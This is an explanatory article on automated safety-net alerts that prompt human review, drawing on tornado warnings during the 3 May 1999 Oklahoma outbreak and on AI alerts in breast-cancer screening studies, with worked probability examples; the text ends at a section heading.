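# Automated alerts that call a human back to the analysis: how they work and what happens when there is no time

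## How forecasters came to use algorithms as a safety net

A safety-net alert is an automated alert that prompts a person to reanalyse a case but leaves the decision to them. The person does the main work, such as forecasting from radar, reading a mammogram or keeping aircraft apart, while a computer checks the same data and sounds or flashes an alert when something meets its criteria. The alert can help only if the person has missed something and still has time to reanalyse the case and correct the mistake.

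By 2000, forecasters in the US National Weather Service (NWS) were describing their tornado algorithms as a "safety net." Tornado warning is a good case for studying automated alerts because forecasters must decide quickly, lives depend on their decisions, and the outcome is usually known within the hour. But an alert helps only if the forecaster has time to return to the data, and on the worst tornado days they may not.

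### Reading a storm

The NWS issues tornado warnings from local forecast offices, each responsible for a block of counties. In severe weather, a warning forecaster reads Doppler radar, starting with the base data, the radar measurements before any algorithm has interpreted them. Reflectivity, the strength of the returning echo, shows where the rain and hail are. Radial velocity shows how fast they are moving towards or away from the radar, so strong inbound and outbound winds side by side indicate rotation. The antenna sweeps at one elevation angle after another, and the forecaster combines the sweeps into a three-dimensional picture of the storm.

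The forecaster compares that picture with a conceptual model, which describes the structure and life cycle of a given kind of storm. The most important model for violent tornadoes is the supercell, a thunderstorm with a large rotating updraft. *Severe Weather 101*, a guide from the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), says the rotating region, or mesocyclone, is usually 2 to 6 miles across, much wider than any tornado that may form inside it. The NWS's Warning Decision Training Branch teaches forecasters to use base products both to recognise features such as hook echoes and hail cores and to apply the conceptual models that make storm analysis quicker.

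Meteorologists call this kind of reading subjective analysis, meaning that a trained person interprets the observations using what is known about storms, whereas an algorithm would apply fixed criteria.

*Warning Decision Making Process During the 3 May 1999 Tornado Outbreak*, a September 2000 conference paper by Quoetone, Andra and Bunting, notes that forecasters have on numerous occasions downgraded a tornado warning, or let it expire, shortly before a damaging tornado struck a town. Each time, the decision seemed justified because the storm's top had come down, its reflectivity had lost its structure, and the mesocyclone had shrunk or vanished. A dying storm shows these signs, but so does a supercell that produces tornadoes in cycles during its collapse phase, when a tornado is most likely. A forecaster who knows only the current image will probably conclude that the storm is dying.

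Radar cannot detect anything directly above itself or below its horizon, and errors in the velocity data can hide rotation or imitate it, so forecasters look at a storm from more than one radar where they can. Quoetone, Ferree and colleagues, who studied how expert warning forecasters work, list spotter reports, the surrounding atmosphere, the storm's history, the time of day and the likely public response among the inputs besides radar. The forecaster weighs all this against a threshold for warning that varies. Quoetone, Andra and Bunting compare it to the standard of proof in a courtroom, which can range from a preponderance of the evidence to proof beyond reasonable doubt, depending on the threat and on who is deciding.

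Algorithms scan the same radar data. Their output is one form of automated guidance, which covers any detection, probability or forecast that a machine gives to the person who decides. NSSL's mesocyclone algorithm searches for rotation that meets set criteria for size, strength, vertical depth and duration. Its Tornado Detection Algorithm searches for the tornadic vortex signature, which is smaller and more intense. Zittel, Fresch and colleagues described the change this algorithm brought to the operational radars in the late 1990s in *The New Tornadic Vortex Signature Detection Algorithm (TDA) for Build 10*. The old algorithm looked for the signature only as part of its search for mesocyclones, whereas the new one could report a signature where no mesocyclone had been found, and users could expect more detections.

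An algorithm is useful as a safety net because a forecaster has more radar products available than anyone can examine while composing a warning. Holiday notes in a 2025 student paper that going through them can itself become a distraction. An algorithm does not tire or lose track of a storm in the corner of the screen. But it cannot recognise a velocity value as an artefact unless somebody has written a rule for that artefact.

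### How to score a warning

Four measures recur in any discussion of warnings and alerts, and small numbers make them easier to keep apart.

Suppose an office issues ten tornado warnings in a season, and eight tornadoes strike its counties. A different tornado follows each of six warnings, and the other four are false alarms. The office's probability of detection, the share of real events it warned of, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event followed, is 4/10, or 0.4. Its positive predictive value, the share of warnings that were right, is 6/10, or 0.6. This value always equals one minus the false-alarm ratio.

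Probability of detection divides by the number of tornadoes, while the false-alarm ratio divides by the number of warnings, so an office that warns more freely tends to improve its probability of detection but worsen its false-alarm ratio. Lead time measures timing separately, as the interval between a warning and the event it concerns. A warning at 6:00 for a tornado that touches down at 6:13 has a lead time of 13 minutes.

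All four apply to an algorithm's alerts as well as to a forecaster's warnings. If an algorithm raises twenty alerts and five are right, its positive predictive value is 0.25. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much work each alert makes for the person who has to check it.

### The evening of 3 May 1999

The case that established the idea of a safety net in the literature on tornado warnings began as an ordinary severe-weather day. According to the National Weather Service's official assessment, *Oklahoma/Southern Kansas Tornado Outbreak of May 3, 1999* (1999), national forecasters rated the risk over Oklahoma as slight that morning, then raised it to moderate around 11 a.m. and to high at 3:49 p.m. Most of the staff at the forecast office in Norman, just south of Oklahoma City, expected hail, strong winds and perhaps a few tornadoes, mainly after dark.

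The Norman office issued its first severe thunderstorm warning at 4:15 p.m. and its first tornado warning at 4:47. The tornado outbreak that followed was the largest in the state's history. NSSL's *The Central Oklahoma Tornado Outbreak of May 03, 1999* gives an early count of 59 tornadoes from eight supercells in central Oklahoma alone. Speheger (2002), in *The tornadoes of 3 May 1999*, later reviewed the surveys, videos and spotter accounts and labelled each storm with a letter and each of its tornadoes with a number. The best remembered is A9, the ninth tornado from storm A. It reached F5, the top of the Fujita damage scale, and killed 38 people as it travelled from near Chickasha through Bridge Creek, Moore and Oklahoma City between 6:23 and 7:50 p.m.

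The warning forecasters worked mainly from reflectivity and storm-relative velocity (velocity with the storm's own motion subtracted) at several elevation angles. They used the Tornado Detection Algorithm and the mesocyclone algorithm in what Quoetone and colleagues called a "safety net" fashion, to catch anything they might have missed in the base data.

Norman was also a test site for NSSL's Warning Decision Support System, a package of newer detection algorithms with its own display, and the staff used it for supporting evidence and high-resolution velocity images. A forecaster who consults an algorithm to confirm a suspected tornado is using it differently from one who is interrupted by an alert. Both happened in the office that night, and the evening's figures do not separate them cleanly.

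In ten hours the Norman office issued 154 products, including 116 county warnings, or about one product every 3.9 minutes. The staff split the area into sectors and at times issued warnings from four workstations. One person did nothing but gather and sort spotter reports. Another watched the automated radio system, which sometimes missed a warning and occasionally locked up. Radars at Tulsa and Wichita, which covered parts of Norman's area, were out of service. When storm A turned towards Norman, the office asked neighbouring offices to stand ready to take over. The forecaster in charge of that storm eventually left to help in his family's damaged neighbourhood, hours before the tornadoes ended.

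As storm A moved into a populated area, the staff expected the usual flood of phone calls but received none, because callers from all over the country had overwhelmed the network and the phones were dead. Until someone checked the phones, the natural inference was that the tornado had lifted or had looked worse than it was, and the staff might have softened the warning. Silence from a usual source of reports is easily mistaken for good news, and forecasters who rely on an algorithm face the same risk when it raises no alert.

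At 6:57 p.m. the office put out a statement headed "tornado emergency", wording that the residents of Oklahoma City had never seen before.

### What the algorithm added

Andra, Quoetone and Bunting returned to the evening in *Warning Decision Making* (2002), an article in the journal *Weather and Forecasting*. They scored 48 tornado warnings and found a probability of detection of 0.89 and a false-alarm ratio of 0.29. In other words, about 14 of the 48 warnings had no tornado, and the positive predictive value was 0.71. (The official assessment counts 70 tornado warnings by the same office. The two totals probably follow different counting rules, since a warning can be counted once or once for each county in it.)

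For the first tornado from each supercell, the office's median lead time was 29 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the Tornado Detection Algorithm.

A storm's first tornado is a demanding test because the forecaster has to judge from the storm's structure and surroundings what it is about to do. By the time storm A produced its F5, it had already produced eight other tornadoes, and everyone in the office knew it was dangerous. Other lead times for the same evening measure other things, and they vary widely. NOAA (2000), the parent agency of the NWS, published several of them two days before the first anniversary.

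| What the figure counts | Lead time in minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All the office's tornado warnings, average | 18 | NOAA |
| National average for comparison | 11 | NOAA |
| Tornadoes of F2 strength or more, average | 48 | NOAA |
| First tornado warning in each Oklahoma City-area county on the F5's path, average | 32 | National Weather Service |
| First tornado of each supercell, median | 29 | Andra and colleagues |
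| The same tornadoes, Tornado Detection Algorithm, median | 2 | Andra and colleagues |

Anyone quoting a lead time for 3 May should say which of these it is. Only the last two rows compare the office with the algorithm on the same tornadoes.

The algorithm was so late partly because it detects a signature that often appears late. Some vortex signatures form aloft and then descend, which gives notice. Others form through a deep layer almost at once, and a project summary from COMET, a US training programme for forecasters, explains that in theory this whole process takes 5 to 10 minutes. An algorithm that relies on the signature cannot give half an hour's notice of a tornado like that. The forecasters warned without waiting for the signature because they saw supercells maturing in an atmosphere that favoured tornadoes. Andra and his co-authors name this proactive strategy, conceptual models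 and expertise as reasons for the results.

The office was always likely to be earlier than the algorithm, because the office forecasts and the algorithm detects. The office's 29 minutes also include whatever help its forecasters had from algorithms, so comparing them with the algorithm's 2 is not a test of people against a machine. Andra and his co-authors report that in one storm the first warning would have come later if the algorithm had not alerted the forecaster.

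That single storm is the direct evidence that the algorithm worked as a safety net on 3 May. The algorithm's median lead time was two minutes, far shorter than the forecasters', but it still caught something they had not acted on. A backup can perform worse than the forecaster overall and still be useful if it catches some of the forecaster's misses early enough to matter.

### Why one outbreak proves little

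This result rests on a single storm. If the comparison covered all eight supercells, the alert brought forward one first warning in eight. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for that proportion runs from below 1 percent to about 53 percent, so the comparison gives almost no information about how often an alert leads to an earlier warning. Even that interval overstates the precision, because it treats the eight storms as independent when they shared an evening, an air mass and a staff. The median of 29 minutes is similarly fragile, because with eight values it is the average of the fourth and fifth.

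The finding about the alert is also a judgement about what would have happened without it. The people who made that judgement were close to the event (Andra worked at the Norman office) and well placed to know what the forecaster was thinking, but they could not test it by rerunning the evening without the algorithm.

The storms on 3 May were also mostly long-lived and separate from one another, the kind forecasters prefer. Brotzge (2013) found that tornado warnings for supercells had a higher probability of detection and a longer lead time than warnings for other kinds of storm, though tornadoes from supercells embedded in lines were slightly harder to warn for. Stronger storms were also easier to warn for than weak ones. According to NSSL's account of 3 May, the long tracks of the more violent tornadoes made very early warnings possible. Forecasters have much less to work with when a brief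 tornado forms within a line of storms. The algorithm may too, so we can't tell from 3 May whether a safety net would catch more or less in such weather. One reason to study supercells anyway is that they caused 97 percent of the tornado deaths in Brotzge's data.

The Norman office was not typical either. NSSL was next door, the networks of storm spotters were unusually dense, and television helicopters broadcast the worst tornado live. The newer algorithms may also have helped. Johnson (1999), writing in NSSL's newsletter, claimed that lead times for tornado warnings rose from 9 to 17 minutes in offices that had used the Warning Decision Support System for two years or more. That would be a far larger effect than we would expect from a safety net that catches one storm in an evening. But the figure comes from the system's developer, and training, staff and radar could also have changed over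 two years. It also doesn't separate the gain due to alerts from the gain due to a better display of the base data.

The warnings were still not easy. Many people came to think of that night's work as "shooting fish in a barrel", and Quoetone and colleagues rightly object. Forecasters understand that kind of storm well, but there were far too many at once. An office can be close to its limit even when each decision is fairly clear.

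### "When time permits"

*Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018), citing the 2002 article, says that algorithms in NWS warning operations "traditionally serve as 'safety nets'", cuing the forecaster to go back to subjective analysis "when time permits". According to the paper, forecasters kept algorithms in this subordinate role because the algorithms produced erroneous detections, forecasters felt some competition with them, and there was a worry that people would misuse the output by relying on it in place of basic radar analysis.

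Karstens and colleagues also warn, in a part of their summary that supporters of this arrangement tend to leave out, that the strategy can limit the benefits of automation. They say this is particularly true when storms change rapidly and are severe or widespread, because forecasters may then have little or no chance to keep up their subjective analysis. They had a reason to press this point, since they were introducing experiments in which forecaster and machine shared the work more closely, but it is still a good one. An alert to look again is useless to a forecaster who has no time for a first look, and this is likely to happen on the days when the most tornadoes are missed.

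The storms of 3 May were severe and widespread, yet the office went on reading base data all night. Sharing the work may explain how. One product every 3.9 minutes would leave a lone forecaster almost no time for analysis. Spread evenly over four workstations, that is about one every 16 minutes at each, which is demanding but leaves time to examine a storm. The split was surely not that even, and the office did not run four workstations all night, but sharing the work would still have given each forecaster more time. Whether there is enough time depends on the number of storms per forecaster and how fast the storms change, and an office controls only the staffing. The type of storm also made analysis easier on 3 May, since a long-lived supercell is still there to examine five minutes later.

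The training material supports a similar reading. The National Weather Service taught its forecasters a warning method with four components: staffing strategy, assessment of the environment, interrogation of the storm, and continual reassessment. On this reading, forecasters should be reassessing storms routinely anyway, so a safety-net alert directs their attention to a particular storm and adds work only when that storm did not need it.

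### Four uses of the same algorithm

A detection from the same algorithm can be used in four ways. As a safety-net alert, it prompts a forecaster who is already analysing the weather to look again at a particular storm, and the forecaster decides what to do. As a first guess, it becomes a draft warning that the forecaster edits, accepts or discards. As a filter, it determines which storms the forecaster sees. In a fully automated system, it triggers a warning without a forecaster's involvement.

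How good the algorithm's results on 3 May were depends on how it is used. Its median alert came two minutes before a supercell's first tornado. That would be a poor record for a system acting alone, since a family needs most of that time just to reach shelter. It would be nearly as bad for a filter, because the forecaster would have seen a typical storm only when the algorithm flagged it, after about 27 minutes of the office's actual lead time had been lost. A first guess would also have arrived late, after the forecaster had written the warning unaided. Only a safety net could be that slow without doing much harm, because somebody had already acted on most of the storms. This holds only as long as forecasters keep analysing the storms themselves.

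## Working out how many missed cases an alert can recover

Most of the Tornado Detection Algorithm's detections on 3 May 1999 changed nothing because the Norman forecasters had already issued warnings for those storms. An alert will recover some events that forecasters would otherwise miss or warn of too late, but usually far fewer than one would expect from the algorithm's detection rate.

### From a miss to a correction

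An alert corrects a miss only if it fires on the missed event and the forecaster then notices the alert, reanalyses the storm while a warning would still help, reaches the right conclusion and acts on it. If any of these steps fails, the event is still missed.

The expected number of recovered events is therefore a product:

recovered = missed × P(alert fires | missed) × P(noticed | alert fires) × P(reanalysed in time | noticed) × P(right decision | reanalysed in time)

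The vertical bar means "given that", and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose forecasters miss 100 tornadoes. Their algorithm detects 60 percent of all tornadoes but only 30 percent of the ones they miss. They notice 90 percent of the alerts for those missed tornadoes, reanalyse 80 percent of the storms whose alerts they notice in time, and judge 70 percent of the reanalysed storms correctly. The alert then recovers 100 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 15 tornadoes. Using the overall detection rate of 60 percent would give an estimate of about 30.

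Recovering 15 percent of missed tornadoes would barely change an office's statistics. With a probability of detection of 0.89, Norman's figure on 3 May, an office misses 11 tornadoes in every 100. Recovering 15 percent of those means catching one or two more, which raises the probability of detection to about 0.91. The gain could still save lives, but nobody would notice it by comparing one season's scores with the next.

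Because the probabilities are multiplied together, raising the lowest one by ten percentage points recovers the most cases. Raising the detection rate among missed tornadoes from 30 to 40 percent would recover five more, while raising the share of alerts that forecasters notice from 90 to 100 percent would recover fewer than two.

The last probability is the easiest to overestimate. A forecaster who is right about 90 percent of all storms will probably do worse on these, because the forecaster has already got them wrong once.

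### The detection rate that matters

An algorithm's overall detection rate is an average over the events people caught and those they missed. Suppose the 100 missed tornadoes were among a total of 500. An algorithm that detects 60 percent of the 500 flags 300 tornadoes. If only 30 of those are among the missed tornadoes, the other 270 already had a warning.

A person and a machine that read the same data are likely to miss many of the same cases. Both can easily detect strong rotation close to the radar, and both struggle with a shallow circulation far away. If the circulation lies below the radar's horizon, it doesn't appear in the data at all. An algorithm with a lower overall detection rate can therefore recover more of the forecaster's missed cases than a better one, provided it misses different storms from the forecaster.

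Breast screening has better measurements of this than weather does. Screening programmes keep the images, record each radiologist's decision and later learn which women had cancer, so researchers can run an algorithm over the cases that people missed. They pay particular attention to interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due.

In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial system on Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021. The system's "safety net" score is designed to pick out examinations that are very likely to show cancer. The 2 percent of examinations with the highest scores included 61.8 percent of all cancers but only 14.6 percent of interval cancers. Using 61.8 percent in the formula instead of 14.6 percent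 would overestimate the recoveries by a factor of about four. The gap is smaller at a looser setting, where the top 10 percent of examinations included 80.1 percent of all cancers and 38.2 percent of interval cancers.

The gap appears in more than one product. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on images from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1 percent of all cancers and 25.0 percent of interval cancers.

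These figures are probably too pessimistic, because some interval cancers leave no visible sign at screening and so weren't missed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37. An alert could hardly have helped with the other 82, since a radiologist who looked again would have seen nothing to act on.

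A fairer denominator is the number of visible cancers that radiologists overlooked. Byng and colleagues, in *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program*, put 374 of 2,396 German interval cancers in this category. Hovda's team, citing the same work, reports that the AI identified 113 of the 374, or 30 percent, when set to 99 percent specificity, meaning that it would flag about 1 percent of women without cancer. The share is the same as in the invented tornado example.

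In the formula, an alert should count as firing on a missed event only if it directs the person to the right place, just as a tornado alert should count only if it identifies the right storm. The German system marked the right place in 103 of those 113 cases, but others have done worse. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers and found that an AI model marked the true site of the cancer in 16 and somewhere else in 11. A radiologist who looks at the wrong site will find healthy tissue and reasonably dismiss the alert.

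Some misses are also errors of judgement by people who saw the sign. The 1 percent of Norwegian examinations with the highest scores included 147 that preceded an interval cancer. One or both radiologists had picked out 51 of these for discussion, and 21 of the women had come back for further tests, which found nothing. Only the AI had flagged the other 96 as suspicious. Forecasters make both kinds of error too. Pointing to a storm is enough if the forecaster never looked at it, but a forecaster who looked at a collapsing supercell and decided it was dying needs a reason to change that decision.

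### An alert that waits for the radiologist

PRAIM, a study in Germany's breast screening programme, provides the best measurements of a working safety-net alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either found them suspicious, a consensus conference of both readers and a head radiologist decided whether to recall her for further tests.

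The radiologists could use their usual software or a viewer with AI support from the company Vara, whose system Hovda's team tested in Norway. In Vara's viewer, the radiologist first reads the examination without seeing the safety net. The safety net alert appears only if the radiologist calls the examination unsuspicious but the AI's score is above a high threshold. The alert marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist then has to review the decision and either accept or reject the suggestion.

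The radiologist commits to a verdict before the alert appears, so the software records any miss as it happens. Nobody has to reconstruct afterwards what someone would have done without the alert, as the Norman forecasters had to for their one storm.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the viewer.

| Stage | Examinations | Per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
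| AI score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 | 19.4 |
| Alert shown, after an "unsuspicious" reading | 2,233 | 10.9 |
| Alert accepted by the radiologist | 1,077 | 5.3 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 | 2.7 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 1 |

Radiologists therefore saw about 11 alerts for each cancer found this way. There was one alert for every 117 women in the group, and radiologists accepted nearly half of them. More than a third of the resulting recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven of all recalls in the group. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those on which the AI gave no verdict. At 99 seconds each, 11 alerts take roughly 20 minutes to read, plus the time for the consensus conferences.

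The threshold kept alerts rare, and waiting until the radiologist had assessed the images made them rarer. No alert appeared in 1,726 of the 3,959 examinations above the threshold, presumably because the radiologist had already found the images suspicious. A system that showed its marks from the start would have displayed them in those cases too, and it would have been impossible to tell which cancers the radiologist would have found alone.

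### How many of the 204 were real gains

An individual reader had passed over each of these 204 cancers, but the screening programme as a whole would have caught an unknown number of them without the alert. For 152,970 of the women, only one of the two radiologists used the AI-supported viewer, and the other could not see its results. If the other radiologist found the examination suspicious, it would have gone to the consensus conference anyway. Eisemann and colleagues' claim that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed is therefore too strong.

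Comparing the groups doesn't settle this, because the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. The viewer's worklist tagged some examinations as "normal" before anyone opened them. Some radiologists read those in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases and partly because their colleagues used it in the conferences. This left more of the likely cancers in the control group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without.

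The researchers adjusted for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read in either viewer, given who was reading and whether the AI had tagged the examination as normal. After adjustment, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000, a difference of 1.0 (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000, well inside that interval. The rough agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but the interval is wide, and the adjustment more than doubled the raw difference. A placebo analysis, which applied the same method where there should have been no effect, found a difference of 0.8 percent, though its interval ran from about −10 to +12 percent.

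The "normal" tag also makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to the safety net. It appeared on 59 percent of examinations in the AI group, and radiologists read those in a median of 16 seconds. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations, compared with 25 among the 107,164 control-group examinations that the AI had classed as normal. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the tagged examinations. The shortfall of 16 could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their viewer, but the tag may also have led them to overlook some cancers. That loss would be small compared with 204, but the possibility is a reason to count the misses a system may cause as well as those it recovers.

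The absence of a tag also affects the first reading, because it tells the radiologist that the AI did not classify the examination as clearly normal. The radiologist therefore had some information from the AI, even though the first reading was blind to the safety net.

Finally, some of the recovered cancers may not have needed to be found. Of the 204, 142 were invasive and 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Ductal carcinoma in situ made up 30 percent of the safety-net cancers, compared with 17 percent of all cancers in the control group. Finding it earlier may prevent invasive cancers later, or may lead to treatment that the women didn't need.

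### Behind the rejected alerts

Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts they saw and accepted another 536 that did not lead to a recall. Nobody can tell from the original results whether these decisions were right, because a woman who is not recalled gets no further tests.

The missing information greatly affects the last step in the chain. If none of those 1,692 women had cancer, people judged every true alert correctly. If just 87 of them did, people judged only 70 percent correctly, the same share as in the tornado example. Eisemann's team planned to investigate the rejected alerts with two to three years of follow-up. The last women in the study were screened in February 2023, so that period has passed, but the results do not yet seem to be public.

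The closest evidence comes from *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), which used past examinations of 45,602 women from two London centres and followed their records for 39 months. In one arm, Google's AI replaced the second human reader. Pairs of readers then arbitrated under each centre's normal rules and decided whom they would have recalled.

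Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4 percent of the interval cancers and 34.0 percent of the cancers found at the next screening round. After arbitration, only 8.8 and 8.1 percent were still marked for recall. Across both groups, human arbitrators reduced the number of flagged cancers from about 124 to 31, losing three-quarters of the chances to find a cancer early.

In 93 cases the arbiters overruled an AI recommendation to recall a woman who turned out to have cancer. Of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, 52 were found at the next round, and 13 were found at the original screening. The AI had marked the cancer itself in only some of these women. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. The AI had marked only the wrong place in 36, the cancer along with something else in 20, and only the cancer in 24.

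The arbiters also had reasons for being strict. Their decisions raised specificity in the AI arm from 88.2 to 96.8 percent, which spared thousands of healthy women a recall. Many of the overruled cases had earlier mammograms for comparison, and in about two-thirds of those, the readers said the earlier images had influenced their decision. A finding that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, but readers who rely on this will sometimes miss a slow-growing cancer.

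If forecasters judged only 25 percent of their reanalysed storms correctly, the alert in the tornado example would recover 5 tornadoes instead of 15. I would not apply that figure directly to weather, because these arbiters were settling a disagreement over old images, with no patient waiting. But it suggests that the 70 percent in the example is optimistic, and that a better algorithm may achieve little if people cannot see why the alert fired.

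The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD found signs that people demand stronger evidence before acting on an AI's flag than on a colleague's. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared the outcomes of consensus discussions according to who had flagged the mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the discussions led to a recall in 4.6 percent of cases flagged only by the AI and 14.2 percent of those flagged only by one radiologist. Cancer was found in 22 percent of the AI-only recalls and 3.4 percent of the single-radiologist recalls. Per hundred flags, the AI's therefore led to about 1 cancer diagnosis and the single radiologist's to about 0.5, with a third as many recalls for the AI. The people in the discussions may have dismissed cancers that the AI had flagged, or they may have chosen well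 among its flags. Only follow-up of the women who were not recalled can show which.

### An extra look after two people have read the case

In PRAIM, the alert came after one radiologist's reading. Other programmes have run the AI check after both radiologists' readings, which makes it clearer that any cancer it finds would otherwise have been missed.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, describe GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. Two people read each examination and settled any disagreement without seeing the AI's results. If they decided against a recall and the AI favoured one, human readers reviewed the case again. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women in Germany. There the AI acted as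 an independent third reader, and its high-scoring cases went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

| Study | When the AI's flag prompts another look | Extra looks | Extra recalls | Cancers | Looks per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | After one radiologist's reading | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 11 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | At the consensus conference | 861 | 149 | 10 | 86 |
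| de Vries and colleagues | After double reading and arbitration | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 |

The later checks needed about ten times as many looks for each cancer. One reason is that the second reader had already caught many of the easier misses. Another is the threshold, since the Aberdeen system prompted a review of 12.4 percent of examinations, while PRAIM's alert appeared on 0.9 percent. The studies also used different products, so the table can't show how much each cause contributed.

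Reviewers in Aberdeen finished 63 percent of the extra looks in 30 seconds or less, and found 3 of the 11 cancers in that time. When they decided against a recall, it was usually because earlier images showed no notable change. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, so the alert sometimes led people to reverse a decision they had discussed. Because 11 is a small number, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 20 cancers, or 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000 women.

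In the Aberdeen study, the images of 4,992 women never reached the AI because a software error ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. The AI could not read another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. It assessed about 63 percent of eligible women. An alert cannot fire on data the algorithm never receives, so an estimate for a whole service has to count those cases as failures to fire.

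In the German third-reader study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and human readers found all four. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but they show why a count of recovered cases is incomplete without the severity of those cases. An alert that recovered only brief, weak tornadoes would be much less useful than one that recovered a few violent ones.

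An extra prompt can also recover no missed cases. Ng and colleagues (2023) note in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* that older computer-aided detection systems did well in experiments but, in practice, led to more recalls, more biopsies and longer readings without finding more cancers. In Ng's study, a radiologist reviewed cases that the AI had flagged after two negative readings. Lehnen's team reports that this approach found 7 percent more cancers than double reading alone.

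### Measuring what an alert added

Counting the accepted alerts that proved right is a start, but it misses the events that neither the person nor the machine found. In the third-reader study, two readers plus the AI had a sensitivity of 100 percent because the count included only cancers that at least one of them had found. Without follow-up, the AI's detection rate among the cancers that both readers missed is also 100 percent, because those cancers are known only if the AI found them.

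Weather services usually know within days where a tornado struck, so they can run the algorithm on archived radar data for tornadoes that had no timely warning and count how often it would have flagged the right storm early enough. This gives the second term of the formula directly. Estimating the remaining terms requires records from live operations of when the alert appeared, when the forecaster opened the storm's data, and what the forecaster decided.

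The first term is harder to determine for forecasters than for radiologists, because forecasters don't finish reading a storm the way radiologists finish reading a mammogram. If no warning is in force when an alert appears, the forecaster may have missed the storm, may have judged it harmless, or may be halfway through writing the warning. Asking the forecaster for a quick yes or no before showing the alert would settle this, but forecasters have little time to spare. It would be better to ask during a simulation with archived storms.

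The cleanest comparison would run the algorithm on every case but show its alerts in only a random half. PRAIM had something close to the half without alerts, because its software also scored the control examinations, and 3,140 of them exceeded the safety-net threshold without any alert appearing. Comparing all the cancers that eventually emerged in those women with the cancers found in the AI group's 3,959 examinations would measure the alert's effect much better than the 204 cancers alone. The radiologists' choice of viewer would still complicate the comparison.

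A randomised trial can also count the events that are still missed. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with 105,915 women, and *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16 percent lower rate of invasive interval cancers with AI. But the AI in that trial determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and also marked suspicious areas for them. The result reflects both uses, and a safety-net alert on its own might do better or worse.

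A single forecast office will struggle to measure even one term. It needs about 80 missed tornadoes to estimate a detection rate of around 30 percent to within ten percentage points either way. An office that has eight tornadoes a season and warns for six of them would need 40 years to collect that many. It would have replaced both the algorithm and the radar by then, so offices would have to pool their misses.

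## Setting the threshold at which the alert fires

Most detection algorithms give each storm a score, and an alert fires when the score reaches a threshold that somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more of the tornadoes that forecasters have missed, but it also sends them back to more storms that turn out to be harmless. Tornadoes are so rare that even a good algorithm's alerts will mostly be false. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many false alerts to accept for each missed tornado that is caught.

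### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a radar network tracks 10,000 storms and 1 percent of them, or 100, produce a tornado. An algorithm that fires on 80 percent of the tornadic storms and 5 percent of the other 9,900 raises 80 true alerts and 495 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 80 out of 575, or 14 percent.

Better detection hardly changes the share of alerts that are right. If the algorithm caught all 100 tornadic storms, that share would be 17 percent. Cutting the false-alert rate from 5 to 1 percent, without improving detection, would raise it to 45 percent.

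The calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

odds that an alert is right = odds of a tornado beforehand × (detection rate ÷ false-alert rate)

In the example, the odds beforehand are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16, so the odds that an alert is right are 16 to 99, which is the same 14 percent. For half the alerts to be right, the ratio would have to be 99, so an algorithm with 80 percent detection could fire on only about 0.8 percent of harmless storms. If one storm in 1,000 were tornadic instead of one in 100, fewer than 2 percent of the original algorithm's alerts would be right.

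An alert is even less likely to be useful when the algorithm serves as a safety net, because forecasters have already caught the easier tornadoes. Suppose they have warned for 80 of the 100 tornadic storms and the algorithm detects half of the other 20. That gives ten useful alerts. If nearly all the 495 false alerts remain, about one alert in 50 catches a tornado that forecasters missed.

Even if most alerts are false, an alert can still be the best available reason to look at one storm before another. In the original example, 20 of the 9,425 storms without an alert are tornadic, or about 0.2 percent, so a storm with an alert is about 65 times as likely to produce a tornado as one without.

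### When an alert is worth raising

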